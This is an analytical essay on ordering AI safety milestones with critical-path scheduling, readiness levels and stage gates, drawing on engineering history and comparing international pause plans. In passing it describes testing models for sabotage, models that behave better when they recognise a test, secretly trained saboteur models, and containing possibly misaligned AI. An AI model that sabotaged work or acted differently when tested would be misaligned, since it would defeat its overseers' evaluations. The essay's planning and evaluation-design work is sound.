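# Critical paths, stage gates and readiness levels for ordering AI safety milestones

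## Where the three tools come from and what each one answers

Plans for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe consist largely of steps, such as a parliament passing a licensing law, researchers finding a dependable way to control powerful systems, or governments signing a treaty. Most also make claims about the order of these steps, because a regulator can hardly enforce a rule before anyone knows how to check compliance with it. Engineers had to order their work too when they built chemical plants, missiles and spacecraft, and three of the tools they developed for this are critical-path scheduling, technology readiness levels and stage-gate reviews. Critical-path scheduling is a way to find the chain of dependent tasks that determines when a project finishes. Readiness levels are a scale for how mature a technology is. A stage gate is a review between two phases of a project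 at which named people decide whether to go on, hold, redo the work or stop.

A milestone is a state of affairs that a plan requires, stated so that someone can judge whether it has come about. An example is "independent review of large training runs is in force", where a training run is the long computation by which a company produces a new AI model from data. "Strengthen oversight of AI" would not qualify, because two honest observers could disagree indefinitely about whether it had happened. A milestone also needs an exit criterion, which is the evidence that must exist before the milestone counts as reached. For independent review, this might be signed reports by outside reviewers on every run above a certain size over six months.

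The planner then has to ask what must come first. Reviewers probably need a legal right of access before they can review anything, and someone has to recruit them. Each of these is a dependency, a claim that one step cannot start, or cannot count as done, until another is done. Critical-path scheduling turns these claims into dates. The planner also needs to know whether the parts of the scheme are mature enough to rely on. A test for dangerous abilities that works on a small model in a university laboratory may fail on a company's largest model, and readiness levels are a common way to describe that gap. Somebody also has to decide whether a run continues after a bad review, and organisations use stage gates to settle who that is before the review takes place. None of these tools can replace another. A planner can schedule the tests for March without knowing whether they work, and a method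 that has passed every trial can go unused because nobody has the power to require it.

In the same example, the companies under review would be frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A law might require review only above a capability threshold, a level of AI ability that triggers stated safeguards or a review, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A developer could answer the reviewers with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already write safety cases for their regulators. The argument would often have to establish alignment, meaning that the system reliably pursues the goals its developers and users intend. Alignment is also the name of the research field that tries to achieve this.

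### Critical-path scheduling at DuPont and in the US Navy

In late 1956 a small group of engineers at the American chemical company DuPont began to study whether computers could help manage large engineering projects. Morgan Walker represented DuPont, and the computer maker Remington Rand lent him the mathematician James Kelley. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) blamed part of the trouble with existing practice on the habit of planning and scheduling in one sitting, which meant handling hundreds of details of sequence, cost and delivery at once. They separated planning, which meant stating which jobs a project needs and in what order, from scheduling, which added durations and dates afterwards. To draw the plan, engineers asked of each job what immediately precedes it, what immediately follows it and what can go on at the same time.

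Some dependencies came from choice rather than necessity. Kelley, Walker and Sayer recall in *The origins of CPM* (1989) that the DuPont engineers' first trial network covered a small plant whose second-floor reactor was too big for the floor opening. The engineers could have left a gap in a wall, but they decided to install the reactor before putting on the roof, which made the roof depend on the reactor.

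In the critical path method (CPM), a job can start when all the jobs it depends on have finished. A planner works forward through the network, giving each job the earliest start its dependencies allow, to find the earliest possible finish for the project. The planner then works backward from that date to find the latest each job can end without delaying the finish. Some jobs have only as much time available as they need, so any delay in them delays the project. These jobs form at least one unbroken chain from start to finish, the critical path, which is the longest chain of dependent steps in the plan. Every other job has float, the amount it can slip without delaying the finish. With invented figures for the review scheme, if a law takes 14 months and recruiting reviewers takes another 6 after that, while researchers need 12 months to build the tests, reviews can begin after 20 months. The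 tests have 8 months of float, so spending more to build them faster would not bring the first review forward.

DuPont's first live trial, on a $10 million chemical plant, suggested what the calculation could add to schedulers' experience. The company's regular schedulers had listed the deliveries they considered critical. The trial team ran all 156 deliveries through the computer and found that only seven were critical, three of which were missing from the schedulers' list. The team also calculated that DuPont could finish two months ahead of the authorised date at no extra cost, or four months ahead by spending 1 per cent more in direct costs to speed up the critical jobs, which were about a tenth of all jobs. DuPont did not realise these savings, because the team's schedule ran alongside the regular one and managers did not build by it.

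While this trial was going on, the US Navy was developing Polaris, a submarine-launched ballistic missile, with some 3,000 contractors and agencies. In January 1958 a team from the Navy, the consultancy Booz, Allen & Hamilton and the aircraft maker Lockheed began work on the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT). The U.S. Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) described the same basic idea as CPM, a network of dependent events with a longest path through it. Kelley and Walker had called that path the "main chain", and Kelley and colleagues credit the PERT team with the name "critical path". They also maintain that neither Kelley nor Walker had heard of PERT before early 1959. That is believable, because Wiest (1977), in *Project network models past, present, and future*, lists similar inventions from the same few years at Stanford,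 in France and at two British organisations.

PERT differed from CPM in its treatment of uncertainty. The Navy team conceded that research and development involves scheduling "intellectual activity", that a pioneering project has little parallel experience to draw on, and that unpredictable results force frequent changes of programme. It therefore asked for a three-point estimate of each duration, consisting of an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic value. The estimates came from the technical people responsible for the work, according to Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues (1959), in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*. From the three values the team computed an expected time and a measure of its uncertainty, and from those the probability of meeting each scheduled date. (Whether any of this helped Polaris is a separate and disputed matter.)

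The Navy team also wanted milestones to mark definite points in time. The charts then in use described milestones with terms such as "evaluate" and "test", which left wide room for judgment about when they had been accomplished, and the Navy and its contractors could interpret a phrase like "successful test" differently.

A planner can also work backward from a desired end state, asking at each step what must already be true for the next step to happen. The PERT team found its latest allowable dates this way, by fixing a date for the final objective and subtracting the expected duration of each activity in turn.

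When the calculation gave a low probability of meeting a date, managers could change the resources, accept different performance or move the date. The U.S. Navy Special Projects Office distinguished the stated schedule, against which managers judge progress, from the actual course of work, which shifts from day to day. It advised changing the stated schedule only after a significant change in expectations, so that people had a stable schedule to work from. Planners now use the term rebaselining for replacing a plan's dates or goals and measuring progress against the new ones. Rebaselining is often justified, but it can make a project that is a year behind its old dates count as on time.

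### Readiness levels and stage gates

Neither CPM nor PERT measures how mature a technology is. An engineer can report that a component will be ready in nine months and mean anything from a laboratory demonstration to a part fit to fly. According to *Technology Readiness Level (TRL) as the foundation of Human Readiness Level (HRL)*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, NASA needed a way to judge maturity as its programmes grew more complex, because the state of a technology could affect technical results, cost and schedule. NASA credits the first scale to one of its researchers, Stan Sadin, who conceived it in 1974 with seven levels. The agency formally defined the levels in 1989 and expanded the scale to nine in the 1990s. A technology readiness level (TRL) is now a rank from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the technology has proven itself in operation.

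In the NASA white paper *Technology Readiness Levels*, Mankins (1995) wrote that the levels serve to assess the maturity of a particular technology and allow "consistent comparison of maturity between different types of technology". This comparison made the scale attractive outside space work. In 1999 the US Congress's auditors concluded that the Department of Defense brought technologies into its programmes at a less mature stage than private firms did, and ran greater risks as a result. The department endorsed readiness levels for major new programmes in 2001. The European Union built the scale into its research funding in 2014, extending it to fields such as health and energy. A planner cannot derive a schedule from readiness levels, because one technology at level 4 may be a year from use and another twenty years.

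Stage gates have no single inventor. Engineering organisations had long divided large projects into phases with formal reviews between them, and NASA was doing so in the 1960s. Robert Cooper, a Canadian scholar of product development, gave the practice its present name in the 1980s, when he developed it into a general method for companies deciding which new products to keep funding. The essential part of a gate is the decision. Unlike at a milestone, the team has to wait for someone to make that decision before carrying on. In the training-run example, a completed review is a milestone, and it becomes a gate only if a named person or body must then say whether the run continues and has the power to stop it.

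### What the inventors could take for granted

From the early 1960s the US government required network schedules on certain contracts, and the methods spread far beyond the settings they were built for. Some features of those settings were easy to overlook. Wiest wrote that the basic assumptions of network models are a predictable set of activities, predictable durations and predictable precedence relations, and expected people to use the models less in research and development, where these assumptions often fail. In their early history, the methods also relied on a manager with authority over everyone in the plan.

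At DuPont's Louisville works, the inventors could rely on a mostly known list of tasks. The plant had to shut down many times a year for maintenance, and staff objected that nobody knows what a reactor needs until someone opens it. Kelley and Walker replied that most jobs recurred at every shutdown, and that most of the others were at least 90 per cent certain to be needed at any given shutdown. Fewer than a dozen typical schedules usually covered the possibilities, with enough float to absorb surprises. The average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, which they attributed mainly to better analysis. This is stronger evidence than the savings calculated on paper for the $10 million plant, but it comes from a very repetitive project.

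DuPont could also base its duration estimates on earlier work. Foremen and works engineers supplied the times for Louisville, and the engineers on the earlier construction trial averaged eight to ten years with the company. The Navy had far fewer precedents, as its own team admitted, and used the three-point estimate in place of records that did not exist. The method let an engineer express doubt about a duration, but the U.S. Navy Special Projects Office acknowledged that the estimate was still only as good as the engineer's judgement.

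DuPont's chief engineer, Granville Read, had authority over both the design and the construction of its plants. When the first results came in, the design division feared that the construction division would use CPM "as a club against them". Read ordered a live test anyway, but limited it to construction work to calm the designers. CPM had already paid for itself, but it still needed a senior manager's support. Kelley and colleagues report that interest in the engineering department waned after Read retired, and that the department did not adopt CPM as standard practice until 1968. On Polaris, the Director of the Special Projects Office had comparable authority. He was in charge of the whole missile system and could act when a contractor fell behind. Readiness levels and gates developed under similar conditions, with an agency or a company judging technologies and projects that it was paying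 for.

A planner can still include a political decision in a network. Kelley and Walker treated the delivery of materials and the authorisation of funds as jobs like any other, each with its own arrow, and a planner can do the same for "parliament passes the law". The calculation will use whatever duration the planner assigns to that arrow.

AI safety plans often lack all three conditions. For the review of training runs, nobody can yet list every task needed to get from a law to a review that would catch a dangerous system, and there are few precedents for how long it takes to develop a test that a deceptive model could not pass. No single official has authority over frontier developers in several countries, their governments, and the researchers whose results the tests depend on. The conditions can still hold for parts of a plan, such as recruiting and vetting forty reviewers, which would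 have been a familiar kind of job to DuPont's schedulers. They do not hold for proving that an alignment method works.

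## How to write a milestone and test what it depends on

A planner has to turn the sentences of an AI safety plan into milestones and dependencies before anyone can schedule the plan or put a gate in it. It works best to sort the milestones by what they record, rewrite the vague ones, sort the dependencies by kind, and try to break each dependency, in that order.

### What a milestone records

Milestones in AI safety plans mark five kinds of event. The first is the start of an activity, such as a company beginning to test its models for dangerous abilities. The second is the publication of a document, such as a national AI strategy. The third is a research result, such as a finding that a monitoring method catches most sabotage attempts in a trial. The fourth is a change in the world, such as every frontier developer now using that method. The fifth is an AI system reaching a level of capability.

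Activities and documents are easy to deliver without any progress on the problem, because the people who report them also control whether they happen. A company meets the milestone "testing has begun" as soon as testing starts, even if the tests later prove useless. Defence contractors face the same difficulty. The US Department of Defense's *Integrated Master Plan and Integrated Master Schedule Preparation and Use Guide* (2023) recommends wording milestones as finished states, such as "Hull Testing Conducted", and keeping a dictionary that defines the verbs. Its sample definition of "conducted" requires only that people held the meeting and produced minutes and action plans, or that they performed the test, so a vehicle whose hull cracked during the test would still meet the milestone.

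Some work never produces a checkable result. GAO's *Capturing All Effort*, part of the scheduling guidance from the US Congress's auditors, uses "level of effort" for management and oversight with no measurable output, where progress means only that time has passed. The auditors advise schedulers never to put such work on the critical path. "Continue dialogue with industry" is level of effort, as is much of what governments promise in AI strategies.

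A plan can still include documents. Publishing a test method lets outsiders find its faults, and a statute changes what people may do. The planner can then make the intended effect the milestone, for example that a regulator receives the reports the statute requires.

A research result can also be far from practical use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check each other's compliance, lists developing well-vetted security designs for AI chips and getting them adopted in leading chips as separate challenges. Engineers can develop the designs without any large chipmaker's cooperation.

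Levels of AI capability belong in a safety plan for a different reason, which is that they act as deadlines for the safeguards. Developers can reach a level before the safeguards are finished, and nobody knows when that will happen. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) compares a developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built so far, with its "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range. A planner who counted capability milestones as achievements would record progress as a deadline approached, even if the safeguards were no closer to being finished.

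### Rewriting "alignment is solved by 2028"

"Alignment is solved by 2028" sounds like a result, but nobody could use it to settle an argument in January 2029. It leaves open which systems it covers, how rarely they may misbehave, who decides, and whether success with one generation of models counts for the next. A checkable replacement, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Part | Wording |
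|---|---|
| Milestone | A named training method keeps a named frontier model from sabotaging its users' work |
| Exit criterion | The model commits no sabotage in 3,000 test runs on realistic tasks. In a separate trial, the same testers pick out at least 18 of 20 models that other researchers have secretly trained to commit sabotage, and wrongly accuse at most 1 of 20 ordinary models |
| Evidence | Complete logs of every run, including runs the testers discarded, and the test tasks, which the developer sees only afterwards |
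| Judge | A named public body with no financial tie to the developer, which rules within 60 days |
| Expiry condition | The result lapses after 12 months, or sooner if the developer changes the training method or anyone confirms a case of sabotage in real use |

The test uses 3,000 runs because a model that sabotaged one run in every 1,000 on average would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 3,000) of showing no sabotage in that many independent runs. A clean record is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000, provided the model does not behave better when it recognises a test. Testers might also find nothing because they missed the sabotage, so the trial with secretly trained models checks whether they can detect it.

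Some agencies routinely name in advance who will decide whether a milestone has been met. According to GAO, the US Federal Aviation Administration records a description, completion criteria and the deciding authority for each of its standard programme milestones.

Expiry conditions are rarer in engineering plans but familiar from arms control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper on when such agreements should end, treats the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 as perhaps the closest precedent. The paper recounts that the treaty had a 15-year limit with a 5-year extension to follow, and that a party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Soviet Union, one of the two signatories, collapsed before the 15 years ran out. An expiry date alone would guard poorly against such a surprise, so the alignment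 milestone also lapses if certain events occur.

The rewritten milestone leaves out the 2028 date. That date is either a forecast or a promise about the milestone, and the planner should say which. The US Department of Defense advises that most dates in its master plans be for information only, partly because a binding date may force a contract change later. If the date is separate from the milestone, a planner can write "we give this a 30 per cent chance by the end of 2028" and revise the figure without changing the criterion. AI developers that publish dated safety goals, as Anthropic does, also have to decide whether each date is a forecast or a promise.

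The new version is also much narrower than the old one. A model could pass and still mislead its users in ways that nobody would call sabotage. Baker and colleagues similarly note that, under treaty rules, even if inspectors can confirm that a model scores below some level on a risk test, someone still has to show that the score tracks the risk. A plan that needs "alignment is solved" will probably need several narrow milestones like this one, and readers can then dispute whether the list is complete.

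### Five kinds of dependency

*Activity Sequencing*, a chapter of a standard project-management text, divides dependencies into mandatory ones, which are inherent in the work; discretionary ones, which the planners choose; and external ones, which involve activities outside the project. DuPont's decision to install a reactor before the roof was discretionary. AI safety plans need a finer division, because when they say one step "must" come first, "must" may refer to any of five obstacles.

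A dependency is logical if the later step cannot happen without the earlier one. For example, inspectors cannot analyse data from a network tap, a device that intercepts traffic between AI chips, until someone has built the tap.

With an evidential dependency, the later step can happen before the earlier one, but nobody should trust its result until the earlier one is done. For example, a developer can publish a safety case that relies on a test for bioweapons skills before anyone has shown that the test detects those skills when a model has them.

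Two steps have a resource dependency when they need the same people or computers. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens (2026) points out that Google's April 2025 safety plan works only if the company later gives alignment research enough computing power, even though it could use that power more profitably elsewhere.

A step depends legally on an earlier one if it would be unlawful or have no legal force without that earlier step. For example, an employee under a confidentiality agreement takes a serious risk by reporting a secret training run, so a whistleblower programme may have to wait for a law that protects her.

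A milestone has a political dependency when it needs someone's consent. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust rivals to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

The planner can use the label to identify what might remove the obstacle. Hiring can end a resource dependency and a legislature can end a legal one, but neither will produce data from a device that does not exist. Evidential dependencies are the easiest to skip under pressure, because work can continue without the evidence. Political dependencies can change very quickly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks severe enough to bring about deep and fairly rapid cooperation, even between geopolitical rivals. A planner who had estimated ten years for such an agreement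 would have been wrong, and engineering experience would not have corrected the estimate.

### Trying to break each link

A dependency between two steps can sound obvious and still be false, and people then wait for something they do not need. The planner should ask whether the later step could happen without the earlier one, whether that has ever happened elsewhere, and whether a partial version of the earlier step would be enough.

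States limited nuclear testing before they had an agreed system to check on one another, which suggests that they don't need a complete, agreed verification system before they will limit AI. *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom have observed a moratorium on tests since 1992, and that negotiations on the treaty to ban them did not begin until January 1994. However, Washington and Moscow had worked since about 1960 on detecting each other's underground explosions. This history therefore supports a weaker claim, that states want some means of checking, perhaps their own, before they limit AI.

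In 1963 governments agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They left out underground tests partly because they doubted that seismologists could tell a buried explosion from an earthquake. This partial ban came decades sooner than a full ban would have, but states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next 30 years. Seismologists reached the standard that the 1963 negotiators wanted by the late 1960s, about 25 years before talks on the full ban opened. The lack of verification had been one of several obstacles, and removing it was not enough to bring about the full ban.

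Sometimes a plan is right that two steps are linked but wrong about the type of link. *Activity Sequencing* distinguishes a finish-to-start link, where the later step cannot begin until the earlier one ends, from a finish-to-finish link, where the later step cannot end until the earlier one ends. "Verification must come before a treaty" may mean only that a treaty cannot take effect until the verification works, in which case negotiators can start at once.

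Leaving out a real link also does damage. GAO's *Best Practice 2* explains that without the right links, a delay to an early activity does not change the dates of the activities that depend on it. If a plan has no link between "tests validated" and "safety cases accepted", the tests can slip by a year while the schedule still shows the safety cases being accepted on time.

### AND links and OR links

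A step has an AND link if it needs all of its predecessors, and an OR link if any one of them will do. Dickens lists eight conditions that Google's 2025 plan needs. Three of them are that capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, that someone can tell which capability level is dangerous, and that AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment. He argues that the plan fails if any one of the eight does. He gives no probabilities, but if the conditions were independent and each 90 per cent likely, the chance of all eight holding would be about 43 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be about 17 per cent.

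These products are probably too low for this plan, because its eight conditions are not independent. Two of them are that capabilities don't jump suddenly and that researchers have time to respond, and the first makes the second more likely. Dickens notes that the joint probability of the conditions matters more than their number, which is only a rough guide to it. He also finds OR links within the plan. Google's idea of using AI to help align later AI could work if the helper is aligned, if misalignment is easy to spot, or if people can supervise the helper well enough even if it isn't aligned.

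For OR links, correlation instead lowers the chance of success. Three independent routes with a 50 per cent chance each give an 88 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If the same event would stop all three, such as a government seizing the data centres, the second and third routes add very little.

A milestone with AND links has to wait for its slowest predecessor, while one with OR links waits only for its fastest. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in chips, network taps, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, and argue that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. As a hypothetical example, whistleblower programmes might take one year, network taps four and secure chips seven. States could then begin after one year if any one layer is enough, but only after seven if negotiators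 insist on all three. Each alternative must still meet the exit criterion on its own. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many people a cheating state needs and how loyal they are, so a cautious government might accept these programmes for a modest rule but demand network taps for a strict one.

Ordinary project networks cannot show any of this. In CPM, a job cannot start until every job it depends on is finished, so every link is an AND link, and neither of the usual diagrams allows conditional branches. A planner with real alternatives can draw a separate network for each and compare them. Within a network, GAO treats many parallel paths meeting at a single event as a possible sign of an unrealistic plan, because all of them have to finish before the event can happen.

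### Breaking a circle

Those diagrams do not allow loops either, yet AI safety plans easily produce them. For example, states will not negotiate limits on AI without tools to verify them, and nobody will pay for the tools until states are negotiating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that verification needs substantial political will and testing time, but also that working verification could help bring about agreements.

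The way out is to notice that "verification tools" and "negotiations" each name a series of things. Once the planner splits them into versions, the loop opens into a chain:

1. Engineers build a prototype network tap and invite others to defeat it.
2. Officials from two rival states hold technical talks, with no treaty on the table, and agree on what a trial should measure.
3. Each state lets the other's experts watch a pilot in one data centre.
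4. The governments open negotiations on a narrow rule that the pilot has shown they can check.
5. Manufacturers produce the taps in quantity, and the agreement takes effect when the taps meet its exit criterion.

The prototype needs a customer who wants it before there is a treaty. Export control could provide one. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to whole countries, and Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how buyers use the chips could replace some of these bans and bring American companies more revenue. A government could also pay for the work directly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which describes a state-run effort to build artificial general intelligence, proposes a dedicated project in a US national laboratory to develop methods for verifying treaties on powerful AI.

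The nuclear test ban followed roughly this course. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, records that a Group of Scientific Experts worked for twenty years from 1976, with Frode Ringdal of the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR as its scientific secretary throughout. The group belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and included experts from both sides of the Cold War. In 1987 it agreed to hold a large international trial of methods for exchanging and analysing seismic data. A third trial began full-scale operation in January 1995, a year into the treaty negotiations. By then, negotiators could draw on a system that scientists had already tested twice.

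Splitting the steps removes the logical obstacle but not the political one. The group's work is good evidence that rivals will do technical work together before they are ready to negotiate. But seventeen years passed between the group's first year and the decision to open talks, so it is poor evidence that such work brings negotiations closer.

### Waystations

A planner may also have to choose which milestones to aim for instead of taking them from the plan, and Carlsmith offers a way to choose. He calls an intermediate goal a "waystation" and values it for what it makes possible afterwards: "a good waystation makes it clear why the path becomes much easier from there." His examples include a global pause on frontier AI development, AI systems that can safely do alignment research, formal proofs that an AI system has certain safety properties, and "enhanced human labor", which might come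 from running detailed copies of human brains on computers.

To count as a waystation under this definition, a milestone needs an exit criterion and an account of who will do what with the time it provides. For a global pause, the exit criterion might be that no company starts a training run above a certain size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a Californian research group that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. Carlsmith understands its leaders to favour a pause followed by enhanced human labour, which could then work on alignment. If the enhancement never comes, this plan cannot use the time gained from the pause.

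Carlsmith also applies something like the test for kinds of dependency. Advanced AI might help bring about a pause by improving risk assessment, negotiation and monitoring. But if states could in principle stop now and lack only the political will, he doubts that AI labour alone would help much, though a better understanding of the risks might. A planner who mistook that political dependency for a technical one could spend years building tools that don't bring a pause closer.

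People can also disagree about whether a waystation is the final goal. In a comment on the essay, Chris Leong proposed the term "endgame" for a state in which the existential risk from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough to let humanity plan carefully. A fifty-year pause might be an endgame in one strategy and an interval in another, in which case the two would need different expiry conditions for the same milestone.

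### One shared plan or several

Carlsmith sees no need to settle on a single waystation, since people can work towards many at once. Others want the field to agree on one central plan, public and regularly updated. Their best argument is that such a plan would expose work that falls between specialisms and show funders where to send people. For example, if researchers find a reliable way to control even a hostile AI system, someone must still make every developer use it. If technical researchers and policy specialists each plan only their own part, nobody may be working on that. Supporters also argue that a single plan would reduce duplicated work, and that even a flawed one would help because critics could see what to fix. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, likewise holds in its textbook that a public plan is better than none.

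The main objection to a single plan is that if its assumptions are wrong, the whole field will have followed them, and an unpopular idea that might have worked will have lost its funding. Dickens prefers what he calls breadth-first plans, in which several actions depend on different conditions, so that some still work when others fail. The field would also find it hard to agree on one plan. In 17 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), experts opposed the field's standard views more often than the interviewer had expected. BlueDot Impact (2025), which runs AI safety courses, published a list of separate routes to success that its author drew up after reading more than 50 plans.

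Supporters reply that a central plan can itself call for a wide search. This concedes most of the objection and suggests that the two sides disagree about what should be shared. Nearly all the benefits claimed for a central plan come from a shared list of milestones, with their exit criteria and the links between them. Such a list can include OR links and rival routes and still show that nobody is working on adoption. The danger comes from committing most of the money and people to one route.

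A common list would not remove every conflict, because some routes exclude each other. In BlueDot Impact's first route, a coalition of safety-minded countries races to build advanced AI before anyone else, while a global pause requires those same countries to stop. A government has to choose between the two, even though researchers can study both.

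## The order of steps in plans built on an international agreement

Three groups have described the pause route in enough detail to check how its steps connect. All three want governments to hold back superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at every mental task) until researchers know how to make it safe. They differ on what has to come first and whether companies should keep building stronger AI in the meantime.

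### A Narrow Path: national laws first

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, is the earliest of the three plans and divides the work into phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries immediately adopt laws, institutions and policies that prevent the development of AI nobody can control. In Phase 1, Stability, international institutions keep those measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states or rogue projects. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists lay the foundations for powerful AI that stays under human control, including ways to measure intelligence and to engineer systems that are safe by design.

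The blogger starship006 (2024) lists Phase 0's four conditions and considers them costly and probably unpopular. No AI may improve other AIs, be capable of breaking out of its environment, or operate without bounds. The fourth condition limits general intelligence so that AI stays below superhuman level at general tasks.

| Earlier step | Later step | Kind of link | Reason given | Date or duration |
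|---|---|---|---|---|
| National measures stop uncontrollable AI (Phase 0) | International institutions secure them (Phase 1) | Political | Rivalry or rogue projects could undo national measures | Phase 0 at once, to last 20 years |
| Phases 0 and 1 succeed | Scientists develop controllable powerful AI (Phase 2) | Resource | Humanity can then focus on the science | None |
| Someone can measure general intelligence | Governments enforce a limit on it (Phase 0) | Evidential | None; the condition implies the link | None |

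The plan's summary argues that Phase 1 is needed but gives no reason for putting national laws before it or Phase 2 last. Scientists could start the Phase 2 work today. Phase 0 even depends on some of that work, because it limits general intelligence and the science of measuring general intelligence belongs to Phase 2. Governments would have to begin with a substitute limit, such as a cap on the computing power used in training.

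The summary does not derive the 20 years either. Miotti and colleagues began by asking what would solve the problem for at least that long, so the figure looks like a requirement for Phase 0 rather than an estimate of its effect. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. National laws could therefore hold for 20 years only if nearly every country able to build superintelligence passed and kept them, which is what Phase 1 is supposed to secure. Phase 1 has very little float if only a few countries start alone.

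### A treaty with no end date

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released their draft treaty in November 2025. A shorter version appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

This treaty needs little new technology before it can start. In 2025 its drafters believed the measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them at once. They thought the missing step was political, because neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, slightly less than some near-frontier models of August 2025 had needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster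 more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. A cluster of exactly 16 would need about two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

The restriction can begin before verification technology is mature, because owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off. Inspectors would start with physical access to the sites. Scher and colleagues expect secure remote monitoring to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, owners would have to leave chips idle wherever verification is too weak.

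Restrictions on research have to start at the same time as the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount. If that continued, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three to give the same protection.

| Earlier step | Later step | Kind of link | Reason given | Date or duration |
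|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the US and China accept the danger | The treaty starts | Political | The two lead in AI and can bring in other states | None |
| The halt begins | Any developer could train a dangerous model | Evidential | Nobody can predict which training run will produce one | As early as possible |
| Governments locate the chips | Inspectors verify what the chips do | Logical | Inspectors need physical access | 120 days |
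| Verification works at a site | The site's chips may run | Evidential | Rivals will not trust declarations | Chips stay off until then |
| Research restrictions begin | Chip limits keep their effect | Logical | Better algorithms need fewer chips | From the start |
| Researchers solve alignment | Governments lift the limits | Evidential | A premature restart could cause extinction | Possibly decades |

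The links about chips are the best argued. The claim that nearly all other states would join rests mostly on American and Chinese influence, backed by shared benefits and, if necessary, sanctions. The second row is a deadline rather than an ordinary dependency. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher explains it by comparing continued development to driving towards a cliff in fog. A late halt would also be harder to enforce, because once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained.

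The treaty has no exit criterion. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, but they leave the details open. The decision would fall to an Executive Council, which must agree to amendments by consensus. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, so either could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely. A country may withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that time it has to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

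In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe six undated stages from the present to superintelligence. They call this sequence a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The two countries first make declarations and fund early work on verification, then notify each other of large training runs, and later test verification methods while they negotiate the treaty.

### Plan A: a pause, then more training

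*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. They present its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments declare their computing facilities, pause all new training runs and negotiate a joint regime. Companies must then publish their algorithms but keep the trained models under guard. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives his own account of the later steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Training speeds up again in the early 2030s, in data centres that both sides audit, under a capability ceiling that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the most gifted people and set those systems to work on alignment.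 Around 2040, if people are very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while humans keep making everyday policy.

| Earlier step | Later step | Kind of link | Reason given | Date or duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China agree | They declare chips and pause training | Political | Both fear losing control, and China is behind | Late 2020s |
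| Governments trace existing chips | Auditors monitor their use | Logical | Hidden chips could train a secret model | 98.5 per cent traced |
| Monitoring technology is ready | Training resumes | Evidential | Each side assumes the other will cheat | 1 to 2 years |
| Negotiators settle the joint regime | Training resumes | Political | Both sides must raise the ceiling together | Early 2030s |
| AI reaches the level of top human experts | AI does most alignment research | Resource | It supplies billions of researchers | Mid-2030s |
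| Guards can contain those systems | People put them to work | Evidential | The systems may not be aligned | Before mid-2030s |
| Researchers establish alignment | Governments hand over control | Evidential | A misaligned system could not be stopped afterwards | Around 2040 |

The AI Futures Project argues for the chip and monitoring links in detailed supplements. It also argues that China would consent, because an enforced tie would suit a country that was losing the race. It assumes American consent without arguing for it, because in its scenario the United States makes only good decisions.

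Alexander allows about ten years for alignment work after the pause of the mid-2030s but puts the handover around 2040. Either the work takes about half as long as he allows or the handover slips to the mid-2040s. He would accept a long delay between the handover and superintelligence, but the handover has to happen while the deal still holds.

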